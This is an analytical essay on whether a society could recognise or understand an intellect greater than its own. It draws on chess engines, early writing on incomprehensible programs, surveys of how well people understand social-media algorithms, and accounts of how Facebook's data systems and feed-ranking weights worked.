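# Can a society recognise and understand an intellect greater than its own? Evidence from internet platforms, games and mathematics

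## What does the claim say, and what would count as recognising or understanding a greater intellect?

Superintelligence usually means an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The wording comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the idea to general readers. Most writing on the subject concerns what such an intellect would do and whether people could control it. A prior question is whether people would understand it, or even notice it.

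One pessimistic answer starts from internet platforms, meaning services such as Facebook and Google Search whose software decides what each user sees. Billions of people use them and few can say how they work. If people cannot follow software that human engineers wrote, the reasoning goes, they have little hope of following a mind far above their own. In steps, the argument is this:

1. People rely on systems that exceed any individual's grasp.
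2. Most of those people cannot explain how the systems work.
3. An intellect far superior to the human one would be harder still to grasp.
4. So society at large would not comprehend it.
5. Society might not even recognise it as superior.

The argument has two gaps. First, its premises about platforms concern individuals, while its conclusion concerns society, which may hold knowledge that none of its members holds alone. Second, people can recognise something they do not comprehend. Doctors know that general anaesthetics work, and rely on them, without fully knowing why they work.

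In 1977 the political theorist Langdon Winner came close to the argument's opening premises. He wrote that nobody could any longer understand how the parts of a technological society were connected, so people had to take it on faith that the parts worked and that some specialist understood them. Rosenberg's MIT thesis, *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (1980), opens with this passage.

More recent statements come from canvassings that ask invited specialists to write what they expect of digital technology. Elon University (2026) reported that many of its respondents expect most people to accept the influence of AI systems passively. An earlier Elon University round recorded the view that people value convenience and will keep letting black-box systems decide for them. The Pew Research Center noted that most people who use algorithms daily don't know how they work. Alf Rehn, a professor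 of management, came nearest to the final step when he told the Pew Research Center that opaque AI can gradually reduce human agency without people knowing it. These are forecasts and opinions, so they show that informed people hold parts of the claim, but they are far from showing that it is true. They also concern human control more than superior minds, although one speaker on Edge said that an unperceived intelligence might already exist inside Google.

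### Greater in what respect?

Bostrom's definition concerns only performance and leaves open whether the intellect is conscious or resembles a human mind. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote about superintelligent machines in the 1960s, and Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, follows him in judging machines by human intellectual activities. Fox counts a machine as intelligent if it is on a par with people in many or all of those activities, a threshold well below superintelligence.

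Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, argues on his blog, The Technium, that intelligence is not a single dimension, so it makes no sense to rank minds along one rising line. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, a Scientific American review of Bostrom's book, the reviewer takes Bostrom seriously but admits some of this, calling it embarrassing that we do not understand what we mean by "intelligence".

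Kelly's objection works well against loose talk of higher minds, since a pocket calculator beats everybody at arithmetic but nobody thinks of it as a superior intellect. The objection is weaker against Bostrom's wording, because a system that outperformed people in nearly every domain would rank above them under almost any weighting of the domains. But it does show that recognition is harder than it looks, since an observer may see a system win in one domain without seeing how it performs in the others.

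### The novice and the engine

Suppose a chess novice plays ten games against a modern chess engine and loses them all. She can correctly judge from the results alone that the engine is the stronger player, without understanding how it plays. This is recognition, which means correctly judging that another mind or system is more capable than oneself, whether or not one knows how it works. She can also predict with great confidence that she will lose an eleventh game, although she cannot predict the engine's moves.

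She can also check a particular answer, which means establishing that it is correct, with or without understanding why. When a game ends in checkmate, she can use the rules to confirm that her king is under attack, that it has no safe square, and that none of her pieces can capture the attacker or block its line.

She cannot say why the engine's twentieth move was good. It might have been a rook move that captured nothing and made no threat she could see. The rules define checkmate but not what makes a move good. To prove from the rules alone that this move was best, she would have to follow the possible continuations to the end of the game. An essayist in Eurozine puts the number of games in the full tree at roughly 10^120, and points out that a program built openly from such a tree, without any machine learning, would be hopeless to verify by hand.

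She lacks the grade called comprehension, which means grasping why an answer or action is right well enough to explain it, extend it and foresee where it fails. A player who comprehended the rook move could find a similar one in a different position and say what change on the board would make it a blunder.

Someone may know how a chess engine works and still not know why it made a particular move. *What computers shouldn't do*, a brief set of University of St Andrews notes on the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, makes this point about Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

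A verbal explanation is not enough either. The *Eurozine* essay describes software from 2016 that identifies birds in photographs and then gives a reason, such as that the bird is yellow with a black cheek patch. One system identifies the bird, and a second takes the name and picks a description that people can follow. The description does not even approximate how the first system reached its answer, which remains unexplained. A chess engine could come with similar commentary, full of plausible remarks about active rooks. The definition of comprehension therefore includes extending an answer and foreseeing its failures, because a reader can pass on an explanation without being able to do either.

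If the novice copies the engine's moves in a game against a friend, she is deferring to it. Deference means accepting a judgement on the authority of its source, without checking or understanding it. She may well win. Deference to a better source often works, so it is hard for an observer to tell whether a successful user understands anything.

Superior ability is easier to recognise in chess, however, than in many other domains. Every game ends in a result that both sides accept, and the engine cannot change what counts as winning. According to the *Eurozine* essay, anyone can see today whether yesterday's weather forecast was right, but a music recommendation is harder to judge, because a service that plays a genre for long enough may change the listener's taste and so make an unsuitable recommendation suitable. Where a system influences the standard that people judge it by, good results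 are much weaker evidence of superior ability.

### Programs that outgrew their makers

People complained about software that nobody understands long before Facebook existed. Weizenbaum, who worked at MIT and had written ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated conversation, gave a chapter of *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) to "incomprehensible programs". He argued, in a passage Eurozine quotes at length, that teams of programmers build large systems over many years, and that most of the original programmers have left or moved to other work by the time a system comes into use. No single person or small team can then understand its inner workings.

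Weizenbaum concluded that nobody can know the criteria by which such a system decides, because nobody knows the program explicitly any more. He also concluded that nobody can safely change those criteria, because a substantial modification may well stop the whole system from working, and that such systems can only grow.

Weizenbaum's later example was Globus, a simulation of the world economy that researchers in Berlin had written in about ten thousand lines of code. He did not think anyone could ever properly comprehend it. According to the *Eurozine* essayist, the average iPhone app of 2013 was about five times as long, Facebook ran to more than sixty million lines and Google to roughly two billion. Length is at best a rough guide to how hard a program is to understand, and the essayist adds that a single line can be impenetrable, but the comparison suggests that the problem that troubled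 Weizenbaum remains.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, made a related point in 1967. Programmers of complex systems write many processes and can rarely foresee all the ways they will interact. Once several people work on one program, he argued, it is no use insisting that the machine only does what its programmer told it to do, because "There isn’t any one programmer."

All this supports the premise that people rely on systems no individual can understand, but it lends little support to the comparison with a superior mind. Globus was opaque because of its size and history, and nobody supposed it was cleverer than the people who wrote it. An observer who finds a system baffling has therefore learned very little about its intelligence.

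In a critical 1976 review of Weizenbaum's book, the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan granted that programs are not easy to understand and called this a great shortcoming. But he argued, in a passage that Fujita (2023) quotes, that a program is less dangerous if it can show its line of reasoning and answer questions about its assumptions. He thought a competent manager understands the basis of the program's decisions and remains able and willing to override them. He and Weizenbaum disagree partly about whether large programs are inherently opaque or are opaque because of how people have chosen to build them.

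Perhaps the most useful correction comes from Rosenberg, who wrote her thesis under Weizenbaum. She argued that incomprehensibility depends on who is using a system, for what purpose and by what criteria, and is not a property of the system itself, as colour is of an orange. An airline reservation system may be clear to the clerks who use it every day but bewildering to the analysts who have to modify it.

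She also described a way to understand a very large system without following its code. Users of MACSYMA, a big and complicated program for solving problems in the integral calculus, understood it through the mathematics, which is well defined and open to little dispute. The same mathematics let them detect wrong answers, though Rosenberg noted that users can learn from the theory that the output is wrong without learning which part of the program to repair. The method does not work everywhere, because it needs an agreed theory of what a right answer is, and there is no such theory for what a person ought to see next on Facebook.

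Rosenberg thought that users who have neither a theory nor the time to check must either redo the computer's work or accept its output uncritically. She described uncritical acceptance as crossing a threshold from reliance to unjustified trust.

### Three sources of opacity

A system is opaque when an observer cannot see or follow how it works. In 2016, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy, lack of technical training, and the scale and complexity of machine learning.

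Secrecy is the simplest obstacle. A company keeps its code private, so outsiders cannot read it. Disclosure would remove this obstacle, at least for readers with the skill to use the code. Another obstacle is lack of training. Reading code is a specialised skill, and most people would learn nothing from a published ranking system (the software that orders posts, results or advertisements for each user). The remedies are education, or experts who read the code on the public's behalf.

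Scale and complexity would remain after both remedies. The *Eurozine* essayist illustrates this with a spam filter they wrote for Twitter in 2008. It checked each account for a few signs of spam, such as links in more than 17 of its last 20 tweets. Each sign added a point, and an account with three or more points counted as a spammer. Anyone who reads the rules can see why the filter rejected an account. With machine learning, the programmer still starts with features of this kind, but the computer adjusts how much each one counts by trial and error until it can tell known spam from the rest.

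With a handful of features the result may still be readable, but large systems are harder to understand. One of the developers behind the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve film recommendations, told the essayist that his team's final solution combined more than 800 models and that there was "No way to comprehend that fully." LAist's *Will Algorithms Erode Our Decision Making Skills* reports that Rebecca MacKinnon, who ran a project that ranks companies on digital rights, told the Pew and Elon canvassers that algorithms driven by machine learning quickly become opaque even to their creators.

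The distinction matters to the platform argument because only opacity that comes from complexity is much evidence about a superior intellect. If Facebook users are ignorant mainly because companies and the law keep the platform's workings secret, or because their education did not train them to understand it, their ignorance is poor evidence that a greater mind would be beyond them. Surveys of users therefore cannot settle the question until we know which source of opacity explains the results.

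### Who is supposed to understand?

"Society at large" is vague about who does the knowing, and the claim can be true of one knower and false of another.

The claim about comprehension is true if the knower is an individual, and it was true long before platforms existed. Stanisław Lem, the Polish novelist and essayist, wrote in 1964 that no one person understands how all the machinery of modern industrial society is built, and that only society as a whole has this knowledge. He added that cybernetics, the science of control and communication, could in theory produce devices whose structure nobody would understand.

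The public as a whole understands no better than its average member. It can still recognise superior performance when anyone can see the results. Millions of people who could not follow Deep Blue's games knew that it had beaten Kasparov.

Experts understand more, though usually only in parts. *There's No Such Thing As a Tech Expert Anymore* (2020) argues that nobody fully understands systems like Google's, including their original designers. That may be right, but full understanding is a high bar. An engineer who understands one part of a ranking system well enough to repair it still understands something important, even if nobody understands the whole.

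The pessimist's view is hardest to defend for institutions that pool knowledge. Aircraft makers duplicate safety-critical electronic systems, sometimes four times over, with different software from separate teams, and compare the results. This comparison can catch a fault even if no engineer understands the whole aircraft. But institutions can also lose knowledge. According to the *Eurozine* essayist, the largest telescope in Scotland depends largely on one retired computer scientist who has taught himself the successive layers of its technology in his spare time.

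It is therefore very easy to accept that no individual could fully comprehend a superintelligence. That no institution could recognise one is a much stronger claim, and neither Weizenbaum's argument nor the complexity of platforms establishes it. There is no obvious logical proof of it either, since Fox argues that deciding whether an arbitrary machine is intelligent is not necessarily impossible.

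Understanding may also come too late to be useful. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, considered draughts programs that could outplay their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of learning. He allowed that people might in principle eventually understand any machine they built, but he worried that they might take far longer to do so than the machine took to act, so that criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant." A chess club loses nothing by spending all winter studying one of an engine's moves, but a society deciding whether to stop a machine may not have that long.

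## How well do people understand the platforms they use every day?

The premise of the platform argument is that most users cannot explain how the systems work. Researchers have tested this in different ways for more than a decade, mostly on Facebook. Some asked whether people know that software selects what they see, while others asked people to rate their own understanding or gave them a quiz. Gagrčin, Naab and Grub (2024), in *Algorithmic media use and algorithm literacy*, reviewed this research and concluded that it is growing rapidly but has no cohesive framework. Percentages from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

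### A filter that users did not notice

An early, small but detailed study examined Facebook's News Feed, the stream of friends' posts on the site's home page. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois. They used quotas to make the group roughly resemble the US population in gender, age, ethnicity and socioeconomic status. They asked each participant to imagine that a friend called Sarah had shared a public post with all her friends, and to say whether it would appear in the participant's own feed.

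Twenty-five of the 40 participants (62.5%) did not know that Facebook hid any posts. If they missed something, they assumed they had scrolled too quickly or visited too rarely.

The researchers then showed them an application called FeedVis, which displayed two columns. The first held everything the participant's friends had posted over a period of up to a week, and the second held only the posts Facebook had selected for the feed. Many participants were astonished by how much longer the first column was, and one compared the experience to waking up in "the Matrix".

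Some participants had drawn conclusions about their friends from the filtered feed. Seven had assumed certain friends never posted. A few thought a friend had left Facebook, and others thought a friend had chosen not to show them posts because the two were not close. The paper's title comes from a participant who had decided this about someone whose posts Facebook had probably been hiding.

This is fairly good evidence that a platform can change what people believe without their noticing, but much weaker evidence about superior intellects. A program that hid posts at random could have misled these participants in the same way, because their only disadvantage was that they couldn't see the posts they hadn't received.

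Search engines give users even less to compare. A suspicious Facebook user can visit a friend's page and look for posts that the feed left out, which is how a few of the participants had discovered the filter. Someone who searches Google for arguments about a new tax sees only one of the orderings that Google might have produced. She would need to know the subject already, or look elsewhere, to find out whether that order favoured one side.

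In a Swiss survey by IKMZ, the communication research department of the University of Zurich, 54% of internet users had the impression that services such as Google Search had sorted results specifically for them. Highly educated users reported this more often than others. These impressions may be wrong, and a ranking can also influence people without being personalised. If it favoured the same side for everyone, users would see no sign of personal sorting.

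Long exposure did not seem to help Facebook users notice the filter. The 15 participants who already knew about it had not been members noticeably longer than the others and did not have noticeably more friends on the site. But they used Facebook more actively, opening it 27 times a day on average, compared with seven for the rest. They also included all seven people who managed a Facebook page or group. Facebook shows these managers how many people each post reached, which had made them suspect a filter. Other participants had reasoned that with so much material on the site, something had to choose what to show.

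Forty people are too few for a national estimate. Even if the sample had been random, which it was not, the true figure could easily be 15 percentage points higher or lower. The study is also eleven years old, so its headline figure is out of date.

### What the larger surveys measured

*Kjennskap til algoritmer* (roughly, "awareness of algorithms"; Gran, Booth and Bucher, 2021) compares two surveys of the Norwegian public, weighted to match the population, with 1,558 respondents in autumn 2016 and 1,624 in autumn 2018. Respondents reported how aware they were that algorithms present recommendations, advertisements and other content online, after being given examples such as Spotify and YouTube. The share who reported no awareness fell from 58.2% in 2016 to 40.6% in 2018. In 2018, another 20.8% reported low awareness, and about 12% reported high or very high awareness.

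The question used the word "algorithm", so some people who knew that Spotify predicts what they will like may have answered no because they did not know the term. The researchers acknowledge that others may have claimed knowledge they did not have.

Pew Research Center's *Many Facebook users don't understand how the site's news feed works* (2018) reports a survey of 3,413 adult Facebook users in the United States, in which 53% said they did not understand why the feed included certain posts and left out others. Among those aged 18 to 29, 59% said they understood this well, compared with 38% of those aged 50 or over. Only 14% thought that ordinary users had a lot of control over what appeared.

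These answers measure confidence as much as knowledge. People may mistakenly think they understand the feed, or may know a good deal about it but say they don't understand it because they have high standards for what counts as understanding.

Later in 2018 Pew surveyed a representative sample of 963 US Facebook users about advertising. Pew Research Center's *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data* (2019) reported that 74% had not known that Facebook kept a list of their traits and interests to target advertisements, although any user could open the list on the "Your ad preferences" page. Once the researchers had directed them to it, respondents could easily judge the list, and 59% thought it described them accurately while 27% thought it did not. Users can evidently be unaware of what a platform does even when the information is available to them and easy to understand.

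Those figures are about eight years old and should not be taken to show what people know today. Somewhat newer evidence comes from surveys that Chung and Wihbey ran in 2021 and reported in *The algorithmic knowledge gap within and between countries* (2024). They put nine yes-or-no questions about how social media algorithms work to 5,432 people, selected by quota to resemble the populations of four countries. A quiz like this avoids the problem of people overstating their knowledge. The average number of correct answers was 6.12 in the United States, 6.05 in the United Kingdom, 5.70 in Mexico and 5.16 in South Korea.

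A person who guessed at every question would average 4.5 correct answers. The average American got about 1.6 more right than that, and the average South Korean less than one more. South Korea had the highest rate of internet access of the four countries, so access alone does not produce knowledge. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because the quiz was about Facebook and Twitter (now X), which the South Korean respondents used less than the others did.

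Eder and Sehl, in *Being aware of algorithmic personalization*, surveyed 3,030 people in Germany, France and the United Kingdom in January 2021 and asked about news in particular. Awareness that software personalises news differed with age, gender and political interest. It also differed between platforms, which is another reason to distrust any single figure for what people know.

Newer surveys have largely turned to other matters. *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026), from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, reports on a survey of 7,533 UK adults in the autumn of 2025. It found that 89% felt confident online overall, but only 72% felt confident about judging whether information was accurate. When asked about a scam email, 82% gave a safe response. Among social media users, those aged 25 to 34 were the most likely to misjudge a fake profile, at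 17%, although they are highly active online. A person can recognise scams and fake profiles without knowing how a platform selects the posts in their feed.

There is even less evidence on how well people understand AI answers in search. Podcasting Today's *AI becoming part of search but trust remains with traditional engines* describes a 2026 study by the polling company YouGov. In the previous 30 days, 85% of online searchers in Great Britain had used a search engine and almost a third had used an AI assistant or chatbot. These figures don't show how many people know why an assistant gives one answer and not another. The Facebook figures from 2018 can't fill that gap, because a chatbot's written answer is different from a list of friends' posts.

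### Folk theories and what people can do with them

People who know that a filter exists usually form some idea of how it works. Researchers call these informal accounts "folk theories". *First I “like” it, then I hide it* describes ten of them, drawn from interviews with 40 Facebook users.

The participants in the FeedVis study had theories of this kind too. Some believed that interacting with a friend's posts would bring more posts from that friend, and one ignored certain people to make their posts disappear. Others believed that the feed had room for a limited number of posts, so someone new would appear if they unfollowed one person. A few commented on their own posts, hoping to reach more people.

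Learning about the filter led many participants to try such things. Eslami and colleagues wrote to them again two to six months later, and 25 of the 30 who replied had changed how they used Facebook. Ten had changed how they interacted with friends; some now clicked "like" less often and others more often. One participant had quit Facebook because she felt it had lied to her.

It is less clear how well the theories worked. Most of the participants who had known about the filter from the start had seen that interacting with a friend often brought more of that friend's posts, so this theory had some support from experience. *Algorithmic Knowledge Gaps* (2020) makes the more general point that people learn much of what they know about algorithms by using them. But Facebook gave users little feedback on the effects of their actions. A user who saw more of a friend's posts after "liking" several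 of them could not tell whether her clicks were the cause or the friend was posting more. The follow-up also relied on what people reported and did not measure whether their feeds had changed as they intended.

A false theory can even appear to succeed. Eslami and colleagues mention earlier research on Facebook users who blocked new mothers because they believed that these women posted too many baby pictures. The pictures actually filled the feed because they were popular with other users. Blocking the mothers presumably reduced the number of baby pictures, which would have seemed to confirm the theory. The theory would have failed only later, perhaps when popular pictures of something else, such as puppies, filled the feed.

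A theory like that falls well short of understanding, but it may have been good enough for someone who only wanted to see fewer babies. Most users want something similar from a platform, so they have little reason to look for a better theory.

### Ignorance and incapacity

People can fail to understand something that they are capable of understanding. Most people have used zips and flush toilets all their lives, but many would struggle to explain how either works, and they may not realise this until somebody asks. Psychologists call this tendency to overrate one's own understanding the illusion of explanatory depth. A few minutes with a diagram would teach people how a zip works, so their failure to explain it doesn't show that it is beyond human understanding. It therefore matters whether people still fail to understand platforms after a good explanation.

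People can learn that a filter exists quickly and without technical knowledge. The laboratory part of the FeedVis study took between one and three hours and required no programming. Nearly all the participants used Facebook every day, and those who had never suspected a filter understood that there was one once they could compare the two columns. They also began to see its purpose. More than half of all the participants came to appreciate the filter, often because they noticed that many of the hidden posts, such as birthday greetings between other people, had nothing to do with them.

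More educated people also tend to know more about algorithms, though the pattern is less consistent. In Norway in 2018, 46.2% of people with no higher education reported no awareness of algorithms, compared with 23.9% of those with a long university education. In the four-country quiz, more educated people scored higher in South Korea and Mexico, but Chung and Wihbey found no link in the United States or the United Kingdom. In those two countries, political views predicted scores better than education did, and liberals scored somewhat higher than conservatives.

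The link with education, where it exists, might reflect capacity, since people who stay longer in education may also be quicker learners. But capacity does not explain the change over time. Norwegians did not become much cleverer between 2016 and 2018, yet among those aged 30 to 49 the share who reported no awareness fell from 48.3% to 25.7%. Gran and colleagues suspect that publicity played a part. New EU data protection rules came into force in 2018, and the Cambridge Analytica scandal, over the sharing of data on 50 million Facebook users, was in the news that spring. The researchers admit that nothing in their survey can explain the change, but such a quick fall suggests that people had lacked information rather than ability.

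Studies disagree on whether people who know more about platforms are more likely to act against misinformation. In all four countries, people who scored higher on Chung and Wihbey's quiz were more inclined to do so, for instance by reporting a false post. In a later survey of 348 Americans aged 18 to 25, which Briefly's *Trapped by what they know* summarises, those who knew more about algorithms were more aware of the risks but less likely to correct misinformation or look for other points of view. Neither result shows that knowledge caused the behaviour, but they suggest that a public could learn a good deal about its platforms and still do nothing about them.

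The participants in these studies learned that Facebook filters posts, but not why it hid a particular one. Even with both columns in view, one participant asked whether Facebook was choosing what it thought was best for her to see, and "Based on what?" At the time Facebook used close to 100,000 factors to make the choice, far too many for the kind of diagram that explains a zip. Users might well still not understand the choice after a good explanation, but we cannot learn this from surveys because hardly any user has ever had one. The engineers who build the ranking systems have far more information, so what they can and cannot explain is a better test of whether the systems are too complex for people to understand.

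## Does anyone, inside or outside the companies, understand how the platforms behave?

In March 2022, at a hearing in a lawsuit over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, two engineers who had worked at Facebook for about a decade had to answer questions about where the company kept its users' data. The Intercept (2022) reported on the hearing from a newly unsealed transcript. The court had ordered Facebook to hand over the information it had collected on the plaintiffs. Facebook had at first supplied little more than any user can get from its "Download Your Information" tool, and in 2020 the judge ruled that this was not enough.

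Daniel Garrie, an expert the court appointed to settle the dispute, wanted to know what personal data 55 of Facebook's subsystems might hold. Eugene Zarashaw, an engineering director, replied: "I don’t believe there’s a single person that exists who could answer that question." He said answering it would take a significant team effort. Garrie thought someone must have a diagram. Zarashaw said that Facebook's engineers rarely made such documents and that the code was often "its own design document", which had terrified him when he first joined. When Garrie asked how to find out which systems held data that Facebook's software had inferred about people, Zarashaw said he didn't know.

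Franceschi-Bicchierai's *Facebook Engineers Admit They Don’t Know What They Do With Your Data* includes a reply from a spokesperson for Meta, Facebook's parent company. The spokesperson said the company's systems were sophisticated, so nobody should be surprised that no single engineer could answer every question about where each piece of information was stored. The spokesperson also pointed to the company's investment in privacy controls.

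Privacy engineers in Facebook's advertising division had warned their leadership about the problem in 2021. Franceschi-Bicchierai (2022), in *Facebook Doesn’t Know What It Does With Your Data*, published parts of their leaked report, which compared user data to a bottle of ink poured into a lake. According to Engadget's *Leaked document indicates Facebook has little insight*, the engineers wrote that they lacked "an adequate level of control and explainability" over how Facebook's systems used data. The company therefore could not confidently promise a regulator that it would not use a certain kind of data for a certain purpose. A spokesperson replied that the report did not describe all the company's controls and so did not show that Facebook was breaking privacy law.

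The testimony is strong evidence that no individual knew where all the data was, and Meta did not dispute this. It is weaker evidence about the company as a whole, because Zarashaw thought that teams could find out. Facebook had also been trying to keep these systems out of the case, so it stood to gain if the court believed that searching them was impractical. But the leaked report was written for the company's own managers, which makes it hard to dismiss the engineers' answers as a legal tactic.

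### Rebuilding a map of the data

The engineers lacked a record of what hundreds of other engineers had built. Secrecy, lack of training and the complexity of machine learning do not fully explain their ignorance, since they had the access and the training, and a database table is not hard to understand. Weizenbaum had described the same problem in the 1970s. In a later conversation that Eurozine quotes, he said it was too late to control large systems because they were a consequence of their history, which was no longer available.

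Meta has since tried to work out what data it holds and where that data goes. According to Meta (2025), the company first spent several years listing millions of "data assets", such as tables, web endpoints and AI models, and labelling what each contained. It then built software to trace how data moves between them, because engineers could not keep hand-drawn diagrams up to date for billions of lines of changing code.

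Suppose someone enters "Buddhist" as their religion on Facebook Dating. One tool traces where that data goes by sampling live requests and comparing incoming data with what is written to logs and databases. If the word "Buddhist" turns up inside a longer record, the tool marks a likely flow with high confidence. But if a user enters two religions and the software records only the number 2, the tool finds no match even though information about religion has passed through, so human reviewers have to look at cases like this. Other tools analyse the code without running it, which catches more possible flows but also some that never happen in practice. Engineers then follow the flows outward from the starting point, discard the branches that contain no religious data, and repeat the search from those that remain.

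According to Meta, engineers found the raw results overwhelmingly complex when they first tried to use them, and the company had to build more tools to narrow the results down. The map has continued to grow. *Architecting Scalable Data Lineage Graph for Privacy Compliance and Agentic Analysis* (Jha and Aydin, 2026), a conference talk by two Meta employees, reports that it has billions of connections.

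These are the company's own accounts, and neither gives a figure for how much of the system the map covers. If they are broadly right, Weizenbaum was too pessimistic, because the company recovered knowledge that none of its employees had, though this took years of work and a great deal of extra software.

The map does not answer the question that users ask about their feeds. It can show that data about religion goes into the model that recommends matches on Facebook Dating, but not how the model uses that data to rank one person above another.

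### How a ranking system orders posts

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks outsiders exaggerate how mysterious ranking systems are. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), he argues that the systems are easy to understand in outline and that those of the major platforms are more alike than different. He worked out Facebook's method from the company's descriptions and documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former employee.

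A large platform usually starts by making a quick, rough selection of a few hundred posts from those available. For each of these, a machine-learning model estimates the probability that the user will like it, comment on it, reshare it and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a weight that staff have chosen, and adds up the results. Facebook also adjusted the total according to how close the user was to the person who posted. The posts then appear in roughly descending order of score, with some changes for variety, so that one friend's posts do not fill the feed.

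The weights can matter a great deal. In 2018, Facebook counted a reshare 30 times as heavily as a like, and in 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5. Suppose a user's friends have posted a wedding photo and an argument about taxes, and the system considers only likes and reshares. The probabilities below are invented, but they are small because users on most platforms engage with less than 1% of the posts recommended to them, according to Narayanan.

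| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reshare | Score if a reshare counts 30 | Score if a reshare counts 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wedding photo | 0.8% | 0.02% | 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 | 0.8 + 0.03 = 0.83 |
| Tax argument | 0.2% | 0.08% | 0.2 + 2.4 = 2.6 | 0.2 + 0.12 = 0.32 |

The tax argument ranks first with the 2018 weight, and the wedding photo ranks first with the 2020 weight. The order switches when a reshare counts as much as ten likes. The posts and the user's tastes stay the same, and anyone can work out why the order changes using simple multiplication.

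It is much harder to explain why the model put the chance of a like at 0.8%. In effect, the model estimates how similar users reacted to similar posts, and it works out what counts as similar from records of past behaviour. Narayanan illustrates this with a method that did well in the Netflix Prize. The method uses a grid with a row for each user and a column for each video. Most of the cells are empty because most people have seen few of the videos. The method finds a short list of numbers for each user and each video that, when combined, roughly reproduce the reactions already in the grid. It can then use these numbers to predict the missing reactions.

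In his toy example, some videos are funny, some are informative, and users like one or both qualities. The method finds this pattern from the reactions alone, but it represents the two qualities only as unlabelled numbers. The grid method is too slow for the billions of posts on social media, but many platforms use a related method that represents each user and post as a point in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. These dimensions need not correspond to anything people have a word for, so a Facebook engineer could print out all the coordinates of the wedding photo and still be unable to say what most of them stood for.

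Facebook's engineers could once explain more fully why one post ranked above another. In 2010 the company used a formula called EdgeRank, which combined a score for how close the user was to the poster, a weight for the type of post and the post's age. People wrote every part of it by hand. If a photo ranked above a status update, an engineer could say that the team had given photos a higher weight because it expected users to prefer them. With the later system, the model might favour photos for one user and events for another without anyone having decided that it should.

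### Learning what a change does without learning why

Engineers who can't predict the effect of a change from the model's internal numbers can still measure it with an A/B test. They give the change to a random selection of users and compare them with users who didn't get it.

Suppose Facebook's engineers want to know whether a lower reshare weight would drive people away. They could apply the new weight to a random 1% of users and keep the old one for everybody else. If the 1% open the app slightly less often than the rest over the next two weeks, the new weight is almost certainly responsible, because with so many users the two groups would otherwise have behaved almost identically. But the engineers would not know why. The users might have missed the arguments, or seen the same few friends too often, or received fewer notifications because their own posts reached fewer people. The company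 can decide whether to keep the new weight without finding out which explanation is right.

In a real case of this pattern from early 2021, Facebook surveyed users about which posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and trained models to tell them apart. Posts that reached more people were more likely to be bad, so the company wanted to rank bad posts lower. According to Narayanan, the first model suppressed objectionable content, but people also opened the app less often, and Facebook deployed a weaker version. Facebook used the survey answers in place of a theory of what is good for the world. Narayanan points out that nobody at the company had set out such a theory.

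This kind of knowledge falls short of understanding, because an A/B test shows only what one change did to one set of measurements over one period. Facebook found, for example, that sending more notifications increased engagement in the short term but reduced it over a year. A company that had run only the short test would have drawn the wrong conclusion. But a company can't run every test for a year, and a user who leaves after six months has been through many changes, any of which might be the reason.

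Companies can also measure the wrong thing. Before 2012, YouTube, which Google owns, ranked videos by how likely people were to click on them. Video makers responded with misleading and often sexualised thumbnails, and YouTube switched to predicting how long people would watch. Those thumbnails would have scored well on a test that counted clicks. This is the clearest example from a Google service, but it doesn't fully apply to Google Search, where the user's search term limits what the ranking system can show.

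Narayanan thinks engineers have very little control over the effects of their ranking systems, partly because the problem is difficult and partly because they have chosen to have few controls. They want to treat all permitted content neutrally, and they assume the system will learn what users want better than they could. He imagines an engineer responding to a colleague's proposal to show more posts about work during office hours. The engineer says that some people may secretly want to goof off, and that if users do want the change, the system will learn this without help.

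If he is right, engineers are deferring to the ranking system. He infers their attitude from the system's design, internal discussions that Haugen leaked and opinions common among technologists, so he may overstate how uniform it is. His own account includes an exception, in which Facebook deliberately adjusted for closeness to the poster to favour friends and family, even if this somewhat reduced short-term engagement.

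### The "meaningful social interactions" change

The 30-to-1 weight was part of a change that Facebook announced in January 2018. Mosseri (2018), then head of News Feed, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the company would prioritise posts that started conversations and "meaningful interactions between people". Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said one reason was research suggesting that posts from brands and publishers did less for people's well-being than posts from friends.

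The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported from internal documents that Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained in a 2018 email that Facebook's users were spreading a post that had set people arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on self-care and animals struggled to find an audience. He blamed the change to the ranking. Facebook's own researchers wrote in memos that the changes were making the News Feed "an angrier place", according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Journal series reveals concerns, inaction at Facebook* (2021).

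In Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, a Facebook spokesperson said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and cited research showing that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. That is probably true, but the researchers had made a much smaller claim, and a ranking change can make a feed angrier without being the origin of political conflict.

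Facebook realised in 2019 that posts that spread widely were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material. An obvious explanation is the high reshare weight, which would have pushed posts that were already spreading still further. In 2020 the company cut that weight to 1.5 but kept the weight for comments high. Narayanan suspects that this fix failed too, because divisive posts reliably get comments. He admits that nobody can be sure without more internal documents.

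Facebook's staff knew the formula, since they had chosen the weights, but they didn't foresee what people would do in response, or at least didn't act as though they had. Within about a year they had found a good part of the problem. After a table of the weights leaked, an outsider could propose a plausible cause from that table alone. This suggests that people were able to understand the episode, but that they did so after the change had reached Facebook's users around the world.

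Outsiders can be quick to spot a change in a platform's behaviour but badly placed to establish its cause. Peretti had no access to Facebook's formula when he complained, yet he had noticed from the results that something had changed, apparently before Facebook recognised the problem with viral posts. But he also had a business to protect, and publishers who are losing traffic tend to blame the platform whether or not it is at fault.

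### What outsiders learned from Twitter's code

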